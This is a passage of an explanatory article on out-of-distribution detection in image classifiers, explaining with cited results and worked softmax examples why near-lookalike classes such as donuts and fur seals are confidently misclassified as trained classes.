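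Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confidently mistake a new class for a very similar trained one. They point out that similarity usually helps in machine learning. A network trained on one set of birds, for example, will adapt more easily to related birds than to trucks. But similarity does harm when the task is detecting unseen classes. Their example is an app that mistakes a dangerous mushroom for a safe one it was trained on.

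The best score for detecting an unseen class also depended on the distance. The highest logit worked best from one hop to six, but disagreement among five separately trained classifiers worked better at the largest distance. For birds one hop away, groups of five classifiers reached an AUROC of 70.1% with the highest logit, 67.0% with disagreement and 64.1% with the distance to the nearest training image.

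Detection did not improve at every step. Plants and fungi were harder to reject than animals one level closer in the tree of life. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants appear in the background of so many bird and insect photographs. A picture of a fern can therefore resemble training pictures of sparrows in bushes, even though ferns and sparrows are only distantly related.

### Almonds, peanuts and wood pellets

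Nature photographs vary in background and lighting. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) removed most of that variation in *ICONIC-444* by photographing objects against a plain blue background as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes. Its four tasks include telling apart seven classes of almond and telling apart twelve varieties of wheat.

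Near-OOD in this dataset means any food outside the task, and far-OOD means non-food objects, such as glass and stones, that went through the same machine. Extreme-OOD means ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other public collections. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors, and the table gives the FPR@95 of four of them, averaged over the four tasks and two kinds of network. GRAM, the best of the 22, checks whether features in the network's inner layers occur together in the usual combinations.

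| FPR@95, % | Near (other food) | Far (non-food) | Extreme (ordinary photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

Every detector in the table accepted more of the other foods than of the non-food objects. The camera and background were the same for both, so photographic style cannot explain the difference. The error fell again for ordinary photographs with GRAM and Mahalanobis distance, but rose with the energy score.

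The acceptable loss of good product in a factory is also much lower than the 5% that FPR@95 allows. When Krumpl and colleagues set the threshold to keep 99% of images from the trained classes, GRAM accepted 54.6% of the near-OOD images.

"Any other food" is a loose definition of near, as the results for individual classes show. In the almond task, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts, both of which look something like almonds. It also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which count as far-OOD and which Krumpl and colleagues describe as clearly distinguishable to a person. Yet it accepted only 31.6% of one class of glass shards, although the shards have the same overall shape as pieces of almond shell. Distance predicts the average error fairly well, but neither the category nor a person's judgment of similarity reliably predicts the error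 on a particular class.

### Does a more accurate classifier reject more lookalikes?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their trained classes also tended to be better at detecting unseen ones. On small datasets, the correlation between accuracy on the trained classes and AUROC on the unseen ones was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On ImageNet, across several network designs, it was 0.88 for the Hard classes and 0.63 for the Easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

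They also showed that deliberately raising accuracy improves detection. In one test with 20 trained and 180 unseen classes, the published AUROC for MSP was 57.7%. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and softened target labels raised it to 82.7%, without any method designed for unseen classes. They argue that much of the apparent progress of specialised methods may have come from better training in general.

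Their explanation is calibration, meaning that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. More accurate networks should tend to be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns images from the trained classes. A classifier could be right about 98% of the trained-class images it labels "bagel" with 98% confidence, and still label every donut "bagel" with the same confidence if it was never trained on donuts.

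Contamination of the ImageNet test counts against stronger networks, so it probably did not create the correlation. Later results support the correlation only in part. Lang and colleagues found that training on finer labels improved both accuracy and detection. But when they used training that discourages the network from grouping related species, detection of the nearest species improved while accuracy fell. When they applied this training too strongly, both got worse. Krumpl and colleagues found that larger and more complex networks had no clear advantage on their near-OOD and far-OOD images. A better classifier is worth having, but it helps least on the closest lookalikes, as Rozumnyi and colleagues' results on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k also indicated.

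### Marks that are easier to detect when they match

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, report an exception to the rule that similarity makes detection harder. They trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts. Then they tested whether detectors would reject pictures with ink on the skin. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink is closer to the reddish colour of the lesions.

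The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

Anthony and colleagues found the effect in most of the 40 detectors they tested. When the mark's colour did not match the lesion, detectors that use the network's inner layers lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, while those that use its output or penultimate features lost 1.5. To check that colour was responsible, the team also recoloured the charts digitally without changing their texture, and detection again tended to be better for the lesion-like colours.

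An experiment with chest X-rays gives stronger evidence about the cause. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Detection AUROC was 6.3% lower on average for dark squares than for bright ones. They then darkened the heart in all the training images and trained new networks. This time, AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. The squares had not changed, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned to look for.

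Anthony and colleagues propose that the weighting in Mahalanobis distance explains this. The distance gives less weight to high-variance directions, and in the skin networks, differences in ink colour tended to lie along those directions, with a moderate correlation of 0.47. A large change in colour could therefore add little to the distance. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap between matching and non-matching ink shrank for several detectors.

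These results do not contradict the findings on birds and bagels, because ink on the skin is not an object of a new class. The picture still shows a lesion, and the right label is still either "malignant" or "benign". The detector has to detect an addition to a familiar scene, which it can do only if the addition changes the features in a way that affects its score. A network that responds to reddish patches is likely to respond to red ink too, so the features would resemble those of an odd-looking lesion.

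In a photograph of a donut, there is no bagel beside the unfamiliar object. The network responds to the donut itself, much as it does to an ordinary bagel, which is a trained class. Similarity therefore does harm here, whereas in the skin images it helps by making the network react to the mark at all.

It is not always clear whether a mark makes an object a new class. Anthony and colleagues also tested photographs of metal nuts, with trained classes such as "bent" and "scratched", and treated ink on a nut as a new kind of defect. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 69.8% when the ink resembled the metal in colour and 58.3% when it did not, though there were only 16 such images. Detection might similarly suffer for a lookalike whose only distinguishing detail is of a kind the network has learned to ignore. For example, a network that has learned to recognise bagels by their shape may hardly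 respond to pink icing, even though it is obvious to a person.

### Answering "eared seal"

A system that cannot tell a fur seal from a sea lion could give the less specific answer "eared seal", which is correct for both. Lang and colleagues describe a line of research called hierarchical open-set recognition, which aims to find the most specific group in the class hierarchy that contains the new class.

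Developers can get coarser answers from an ordinary classifier by replacing each predicted species with its genus, family or order. Lang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on bird species named the genus, family or order more accurately than classifiers trained directly on those labels. They measured this on trained species, where a wrong species prediction counts as correct at the genus level if the genus is right.

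It is difficult to decide when the classifier should give a broader label. One natural rule is to name the species if the classifier is confident enough, and otherwise move up the tree until the combined probability of a group is high enough. This helps when the classifier is unsure, but in near-OOD confusion it is confident and wrong. If it gives a fur seal a probability of 0.98 for "sea lion", it will still answer "sea lion" under this rule. A developer could make it always answer "eared seal" instead, but then it would also stop labeling real sea lions as sea lions.

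The usefulness of a coarser label depends on the pair of classes and on what the label is used for. WordNet's closest shared group for a bagel and a donut is "baked goods", which also includes croissants and wedding cakes. If an edible mushroom and a poisonous one belong to the same genus, the genus name is correct for both but doesn't help a cook decide whether either is safe to eat.

Developers could also try building the tree into training. Lang and colleagues added output layers to the network so that it had to predict each image's genus, family and higher groups as well as its species. This improved detection of distant classes and made mistakes on trained species less severe. For species one hop away, AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.3% on birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% on insects, an effect they consider limited.

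They then tried the opposite, the training in which accuracy and detection had not changed together. The extra layers are still trained to predict the higher groups, but the rest of the network is trained to make them fail while still telling the species apart. This is meant to favour features specific to one species over those that all its relatives share. Unseen species did move away from their closest trained relatives in the network's feature space. At a moderate strength, AUROC at one hop rose to 69.9% on birds, with no loss of accuracy, and to 76.6% on insects.

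Training that encourages the network to follow the tree gives the same figure on insects, and the difference on birds is 0.6 points, so the results are weak evidence that a network should ignore how species are related. Discouraging the tree also made distant classes harder to detect, so a developer would have to know beforehand whether the unseen objects will be closely related to the trained classes.

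## Why shared features produce high confidence

A donut gets a high probability for "bagel" because it has most of the features that a network uses to recognise bagels, and because softmax has no other class to give the probability to. The argument has four premises:

1. Training favours only the features that help tell the trained classes apart.
2. The unseen object has most of the features that count towards one trained class.
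3. Features that only the unseen object has carry little weight in any logit.
4. Softmax compares the trained classes only with each other.

Each of these premises has exceptions, but if all of them are true, one logit is much larger than the rest and the classifier is confident.

### A donut among 1,000 classes

Suppose a network trained on ImageNet-1K has four features that count towards "bagel", each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The bagel logit gives a weight of 4 to a ring shape, 3 to browned dough, 1 to a rounded surface and 1 to a hard crust. An ordinary bagel has all four, so its logit is 9. Suppose also that the runner-up, pretzel, has a logit of 3 and the other 998 classes have 0. The probability of "bagel" is then

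e⁹ / (e⁹ + e³ + 998 × e⁰) = 8,103 / (8,103 + 20 + 998) = 88.8%

A donut lacks only the hard crust, so its bagel logit is 8. An inflatable swimming ring has the ring shape and the rounded surface, so its bagel logit is 5. For simplicity, the other 999 logits stay the same.

| Object | Bagel logit | MSP | Decision at a threshold of 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 9 | 88.8% | accepted |
| Donut | 8 | 74.5% | accepted |
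| Swimming ring | 5 | 12.7% | rejected |

Bitterwolf and colleagues reported this threshold for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. With these logits, any input with a bagel logit above about 6.4 passes. The donut would still pass if it also lacked a rounded surface, with an MSP of 51.9%.

If sprinkles were added to the donut and the network's feature for sprinkles had a weight of zero for every class, all 1,000 logits would stay the same. The MSP would still be 74.5%, and the energy score would not change. Only a score that uses the features directly, such as Mahalanobis distance, could change.

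The detector would reject the donut if "bagel" gave sprinkles a weight of −3, because the logit would fall to 5. But training gives the network no reason to learn that weight. For one training image with the correct label y, the usual loss is −log p_y, and its slope with respect to the weight of feature j in class c is

(p_c − 1[c = y]) × f_j(x)

where 1[c = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If no training image has sprinkles, f_j(x) is always 0, so the slope is 0 and the loss never moves the weight. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then pulls it towards zero.

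### Exceptions to the premises

A central claim in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), is that training favours only useful features. They argue that a network that has only learned to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) illustrates this with a linear model. If an unseen object differs from the training images only in directions that do not help separate the trained classes, the trained network maps both to almost the same features. In that case, the sprinkles would barely affect the features that reach the last layer. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for networks trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans. Under their assumptions, the features lose all information about the kind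 of image. Their proof does not cover the differences between two similar classes.

Real networks learn more features than these models do. A network with 1,000 classes might learn to detect sprinkles because they help it recognise ice cream. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) reports that more diverse features can help a classifier detect unseen classes.

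*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the information often survives. Balachandran recorded how a network's internal representation of an input changed when he switched off parts of the network. A linear classifier trained on these measurements, with labelled examples of the unseen class, had an AUROC of 87% to 100% in 19 tests, while detectors without such examples did worse. In one test, where the unseen class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored 51% to 60% and the linear classifier scored 88.2%. Li and colleagues also found that image features usually keep some of the difference, though not all of it. So the features may still contain what is peculiar to a donut after training, but this isn't guaranteed.

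In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) provide support for the second premise, that the unseen object shares most of one class's features. They broke down a network's internal features into concepts that people can recognise. For images that the network labelled "dolphin", the important concepts included dolphin-like skin and a wavy sea surface. The energy detector accepted images whose concepts had roughly the strengths typical of dolphin pictures, including some images without a dolphin.

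However, an unseen object may resemble two trained classes about equally. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that realistic near-OOD images may lie between the directions of the trained classes in feature space. Confidence then falls, but it may not fall far enough for the detector to reject the object. If the donut had a logit of 8 for both "bagel" and "ice cream", each would get 42.7%, still above the 38% threshold. If a third class also had a logit of 8, the MSP would fall to 29.9% and the detector would reject the donut.

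Distinctive features of the unseen object can have some weight, because another trained class may use them, but a small weight barely changes the classifier's confidence. If sprinkles raised the ice cream logit from 0 to 3, the donut's MSP would fall only from 74.5% to 74.2%. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights suppress information that a detector could have used.

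Softmax by definition compares only the trained classes, but the number of classes affects its confidence. In the example, the 998 irrelevant classes add 998 to the total, which makes them act a little like a "none of these" answer. They are the main reason the swimming ring gets only 12.7%. With just three classes, with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the same ring would get 87.6%.

A detector can avoid softmax by using the highest logit itself, which is 9 for the bagel and 8 for the donut. A threshold between 8 and 9 would then reject the donut and accept the bagel. But the threshold has to accept 95% of trained-class images, including bagels that are half hidden or badly lit, and the highest logit for many of those may be below 8. On one network, Shin and Kim report an AUROC on NINCO of 81.1% for MSP, 76.4% for the highest logit and 64.1% for the energy score, but other researchers have found the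 highest logit better than MSP on other networks.

### The familiarity hypothesis

A detector that uses the highest logit rejects the swimming ring because it lacks dough and crust. The ring's air valve, which no bagel has, does not affect the decision. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that such detectors succeed mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, rather than by detecting new ones. On this view, a donut is hard to reject because it lacks few of a bagel's features.

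They first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With a cut-off of 1, images from those six classes had about ten active features on average, and images from the other four had about six.

The missing activity could have come from the background, so a second experiment used PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. Its network was trained on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, with seven others held out, including cats and cars. Each trained-class image was paired with a copy that had the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. If blurring the object lowers a feature's value, the feature must respond to something in the object.

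They then looked at 857 images of the held-out classes. Each feature contributes its value times its weight to the top logit, and they compared this contribution with its average over trained-class images. In the image with the lowest top logit, positively weighted features that respond to the presence of a trained object contributed 6.23 less than average. Negatively weighted features that normally drop when the object is present accounted for another 1.11, and the remaining groups together added only 0.18.

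Near-OOD confusion concerns the held-out images at the other end of the ranking, which the detector scored as most familiar. In these images, the features that respond to trained objects contributed more than they do in an average trained-class image, so the objects had all the features that the detector checks for. Detection was most accurate where the contribution of these features fell furthest below its usual level. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that detectors need more specific features that objects of unseen classes do not activate.

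The experiment gives better evidence that missing features matter than that new features don't matter. Dietterich and Guyer grouped the features by their responses to objects of the predicted class. A feature that detects sprinkles would be inactive in both sharp and blurred pictures of bagels, so it would count as neutral and would not be in any of the groups they compared.

They also derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the highest logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because the logit considers only the features relevant to one class, while Mahalanobis distance weights all features in the same way for every class. Their AUROC figures agree:

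| AUROC, % | Highest logit | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 trained classes | 88.3 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 trained classes | 75.7 | 72.6 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, Easy set | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, Hard set | 73.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 |

All of these networks were convolutional, and the result does not hold for every design. On the vision transformers in the NINCO tests, Mahalanobis distance had a much lower average error than MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on a larger dataset especially helps detectors that use the features directly. The weakness of Mahalanobis distance in Dietterich and Guyer's tests therefore seems to depend on the network, so it is not strong evidence for the hypothesis.

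Another prediction was that hiding part of a familiar object would make it look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the trained objects in the PASCAL images, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. This helps explain why developers cannot require an image to show every bagel feature before accepting it. That rule would reject many real bagels whose crust is out of focus or under cream cheese.

The last prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection, because the network would need more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as the trained classes and 10 as the unseen ones. A network trained on only the first 10 had an AUROC of 75.7%. When they also trained it on the remaining 80 classes, but still took the highest logit among the first 10, AUROC rose to 88.6%. Many features also became more specialised. With 10 classes, most features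 were active on 30% to 50% of the images, while with 90 classes many more were active on only a few images.

This result is the most useful of the three for lookalikes. In the bagel example, a network that also has to recognise several other kinds of ring-shaped bread would have to rely less on the ring shape and more on details such as the crust, so a donut would lose more than one point. But the 10 unseen classes were chosen at random, so the experiment does not measure how much extra classes help with close lookalikes.

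Dietterich and Guyer suspect that a network can detect only the kinds of variation in its training images. They compare this to a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, who raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal stripes. A kitten that had seen only vertical lines later played with a rod held upright but ignored it when it was held horizontally.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to add the missing score for new features. One of their examples is a detector that should accept only rockets but also accepts aeroplanes, which lie close to rockets in feature space. They used a type of network whose computation for a given image can be written as a single set of weights, one for each input value. If these weights line up with the image, the network has used most of what is in it. The novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between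 the weights and the image, so it rises when much of the image goes unused, as the sprinkles in principle would.

Adding this score to a conventional one cut the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. When each CIFAR-100 class in turn was the only normal one, AUROC was 98.5%, compared with 98.1% for the best earlier method. These detectors were also trained on example outliers and had to recognise only one normal class at a time. The results suggest that new features can be useful, but they do not show how well the method would work with 1,000 trained classes.

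### Which label fits, and whether any does

MSP measures doubt about which of the trained labels is right. Near-OOD detection needs an answer to a different question, which is whether any of them is right. The two are separate factors in the probability that an image x shows a bagel:

P(bagel | x) = P(bagel | x, some trained class) × P(some trained class | x)

Softmax estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that the object belongs to one of the trained classes. For the donut, it gives "bagel" 74.5%. That may be reasonable, because "bagel" would be a good guess if the picture were known to show one of the 1,000 classes. But the 74.5% is not evidence that the picture shows one of them.

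Li and colleagues call the two kinds of doubt label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty, and argue that detectors based on logits do not separate them. This causes errors in both directions. Suppose a photograph of a desk shows a laptop, a computer keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, which are all ImageNet-1K classes. If each of these classes gets a logit of 8 and the other 996 get 0, each of the four has a probability of 23.1%. At a threshold of 38%, the detector rejects the desk photograph, even though all four objects belong to trained classes, and accepts the donut.

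Li and colleagues tested five networks on ImageNet images that show more than one trained class, according to labels from Beyer and colleagues. Uncertainty was clearly higher for these images than for other images of trained classes. The detectors distinguished the multi-class images from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only around 60%.

Many images of unseen classes have low uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with four scores based on logits, and the average FPR@95 was over 60%. They also highlight the texture class "striped", on which every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. However, many of the "striped" images contain zebras, a trained class, which weakens this example.

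Label uncertainty still works fairly well in practice for detecting unseen objects, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to improve on MSP consistently. When an object resembles none of the trained classes, the network often spreads its probability across many of them, as with the swimming ring, so label uncertainty can indicate that the object belongs to none of them. But this only works if the object fits no class well. A donut fits one class well and the others badly, exactly as a bagel does, so the detector finds no label uncertainty.

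### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A single network gives one set of probabilities, which may be overconfident by chance. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. With either method, a developer can check how much the predictions differ between networks or weight settings.

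This makes it possible to split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, as when a blurred photograph could show either of two things. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which version of the network is right. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the split is

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

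Suppose two networks each give "bagel" and "pretzel" 50%. The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives "bagel" 100% and the other gives "pretzel" 100%, the average is the same, but the whole 0.69 is disagreement.

There is little reason to expect a model to have higher epistemic uncertainty on an unseen object that looks like a trained class. This differs from the standard expectation, stated in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), that a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty on kinds of images it has not seen. If five networks have all learned to recognise bagels by their ring shape and browned dough, all five give a donut about 75% for "bagel", and because they agree, the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect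 only modest gains from ensembles unless the members learn different features.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that epistemic uncertainty is, in principle, the wrong quantity for detecting unseen objects. As a Bayesian network receives more images of its trained classes, the range of plausible weights narrows. With unlimited data, only one setting of the weights would remain, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every image, including images of donuts, for which the network has no class. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would then detect no unseen objects.

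In one experiment, researchers trained a Bayesian last layer on the features of a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, detection of out-of-distribution images got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

Even unlimited training data may not determine every weight in a network. Suppose the network has a sprinkles feature that is zero in every training image. The weight on that feature can't be learned from any number of bagel images, so it keeps the range of values the developer assumed at the start, known as the prior. Different versions of the network would weight sprinkles differently and so make different predictions for a donut that has them.

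Some Bayesian models do behave like this. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the example of a Gaussian process, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training points. In the version they favour, the similarity of two inputs at distance d is

k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l is a length that the developer chooses. The model starts out uncertain everywhere, and the uncertainty shrinks only around the training points.

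The reply works much better for dissimilar objects than for lookalikes. A donut without sprinkles may have no unused feature, in which case the training images can determine every weight that affects it. The Gaussian process has a similar problem. After one exact observation, a fraction 1 − k² of the original variance remains at distance d. An input at a distance of 3l keeps 99.99% of the variance, but a donut at a distance of 0.2l from an observed bagel keeps only 4%. Making l five times shorter would raise the donut's share to 63%, but a new bagel at the same distance from the training images would be just as uncertain.

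It is also unclear whether ordinary neural networks have the property the reply depends on. D'Angelo and Henning point out that Bayesian reasoning does not guarantee it. Suppose there are only two possible rules, and they give different answers for every input. A few training examples show which rule is right, so no uncertainty remains, even for inputs far from the examples.

They then studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible, to rule out approximation errors as the cause. With ReLU, the most common activation function, uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. In one test on handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit from the trained classes had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because this compares the extremes of each group, it shows that a picture of clothing can get lower uncertainty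 than a trained digit, but not how often this happens.

D'Angelo and Henning also describe how detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with a model's main task. When the data followed a repeating pattern, a prior that assumed repetition cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but it also made the model confident far from any training point. Assumptions that help a network recognise a bagel in an unusual photograph might likewise make it more confident that a donut is a bagel.

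*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, most of them on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images show plants and textures. Credal methods had the best results. They represent uncertainty as a set of possible predictions instead of a single average. The Laplace method approximates a Bayesian neural network, starting from a network that is already trained.

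| AUROC, % | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Bayesian neural network | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Laplace | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Best credal method on near-OOD images | 80.6 | 82.7 |

The ensemble gained 4.1 points on the far images but only 0.6 on the near ones, as we would expect if its members make the same mistakes about lookalikes. Temperature scaling, which only divides a single network's logits by a constant, did slightly better on the near images, at 78.8%. The ensemble might have gained more with more varied members, since Hofman and colleagues started their ResNet-50 networks from existing ImageNet weights, which probably gave them many features in common.

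In another test, the researchers replaced the entropy formula with one that gives zero disagreement whenever all ensemble members choose the same class. The ensemble's AUROC on NINCO fell from 84.9% to 78.0%, because the members chose the same class for most images, whether the images came from trained or unseen classes.

The results on small images are more favourable. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, an ensemble raised AUROC from 87.2% to 90.1%, and the best credal method reached 91.8%. Ensembles can therefore help with similar classes when their members differ in a useful way. But on ImageNet, the ensemble methods took about 25 hours to train on one processor, compared with three for a single network.

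## How failures on dissimilar inputs differ

A classifier can also be confident about an image that resembles none of its classes, such as random noise. Shared features cannot explain this mistake, because noise has no ring shape or browned dough. The classic explanation is about inputs far outside the range of the training images.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that an ordinary ReLU network assigns nearly all its probability to one class if its input moves far enough in almost any direction. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

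Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear formula with added constants. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula for the logits:

f(x) = V_r x + a_r

Here V_r has one row of weights for each class in region r, and a_r has one constant for each class. The theorem requires that no region's V_r has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k with

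p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

where α multiplies every value in the input. The condition fails only if two classes have exactly the same weights somewhere, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

As α grows, the input moves away from zero in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line never re-enters one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others keeps increasing. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of that class approaches one.

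For example, suppose the logits in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for bagel, 0.3α + 2 for pretzel and 0.1α + 3 for burrito.

| α | Bagel | Pretzel | Burrito | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | burrito, 60.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | bagel, 66.5% |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 5 | bagel, 95.0% |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 8 | bagel, 99.99% |

The input looks no more like a bagel at the bottom of the table than at the top. Bagel gets the highest probability only because its logit has the steepest slope. The highest logit and the energy score also end up very high, so detectors that use them would accept the input too. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by a constant only increases the α needed to reach the same confidence.

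Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analyse, do not have this problem. Their logits for an input x are weighted sums of the terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training image x_l. When x is far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because a pixel cannot be brighter than the maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the effect remains within the valid range. They multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then clipped the values to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. With a multiplier of 8.1, nearly nine tenths of the random values end up at the maximum,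 so these images are valid but very strange.

A photograph of a fur seal is not extreme in this way. The fur seal photographs that the transformer accepted using Mahalanobis distance had features about as close to a class mean as those of ordinary images from the trained classes. Making confidence fall with distance would therefore help little, as in the earlier example of the Gaussian process and the donut.

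Hein and colleagues' remedy shows how the two failures differ. They trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, then tested the CIFAR-10 network on noise, on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-100, which contains several classes that resemble the trained animals and vehicles. In a stronger version of the training, they searched around each noise image for the variation that made the network most confident and trained on that.

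| AUROC of MSP, % | Ordinary training | Noise training | Stronger noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Noise training solved the problem it was designed for and also helped with house numbers, which the network had not seen in training, but it did not help with CIFAR-100. The theorem still applies even to the stronger version, although the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

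### White images and fur seals

A camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor may send a classifier a completely black or white image. To test for such cases, Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 sets of 400 synthetic images alongside the NINCO photographs, including plain colours, stripes and several kinds of noise. Any good detector should reject all of these images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that accepting more than 10% of a set should count as a failure.

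The table compares some of these tests with two of the lookalikes. ViM, one of its scores, adds an extra logit that grows when an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an image's feature vector and compares only its direction with that of each class mean.

| FPR@95, % | Black | White | Horizontal stripes | Fur seal | Donut |
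|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 84 |
| Transformer, ViM | 0 | 100 | 0 | 76 | 74 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 77 |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0 | 0 | 14 | 99 | 76 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 82 |

A score's success on one kind of input is a poor predictor of its success on the other. Of the eleven scores tested on this transformer, ViM had the lowest error on fur seals, but it accepted every white image. On ConvNeXt, cosine similarity rejected all the black, white and striped images but accepted every fur seal.

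Failures on plain images are common among detectors that use the features directly. ViM and Mahalanobis distance each failed several of the synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Some of these detectors do best on natural photographs, so a developer who looked only at an average over photographs would miss the failures.

A distance-based detector can accept a black image, possibly because Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over many features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 around the class mean. A typical trained-class image then has a squared distance of about 1,000. If a blank image's features are all half a standard deviation from the mean, its squared distance is only 250, and the detector scores it as more familiar than almost any real photograph. The good results of cosine similarity fit this explanation, since small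 feature values alone would not raise an image's score.

### Larger gains on far images

Many newer detectors have improved much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Shin and Kim report these figures for ResNet-50:

| AUROC, % | Near | Far | Change from MSP, near | Change from MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | | |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.6 | 90.3 | −7.5 | +5.1 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
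| NNGuide | 77.5 | 94.6 | +1.5 | +9.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | +2.2 | +10.5 |

The difference is even clearer in the error rates. Replacing MSP with ASH cuts FPR@95 from 51.5% to 19.5% on far images, but only from 65.7% to 63.3% on near images.

According to Shin and Kim, the gap arises because a far image mostly fails to activate the features characteristic of its predicted class, while a near image activates them much as a real member of the class does. A detector that measures how strongly or how typically an image activates the network can therefore identify far images much more easily than near ones.

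The nearest-neighbour score is the distance between an image's features and those of a nearby training image, usually the k-th closest. This distance may be large for a picture of a fern when the training images are all of animals, but it is small for a picture of a donut when they include bagels.

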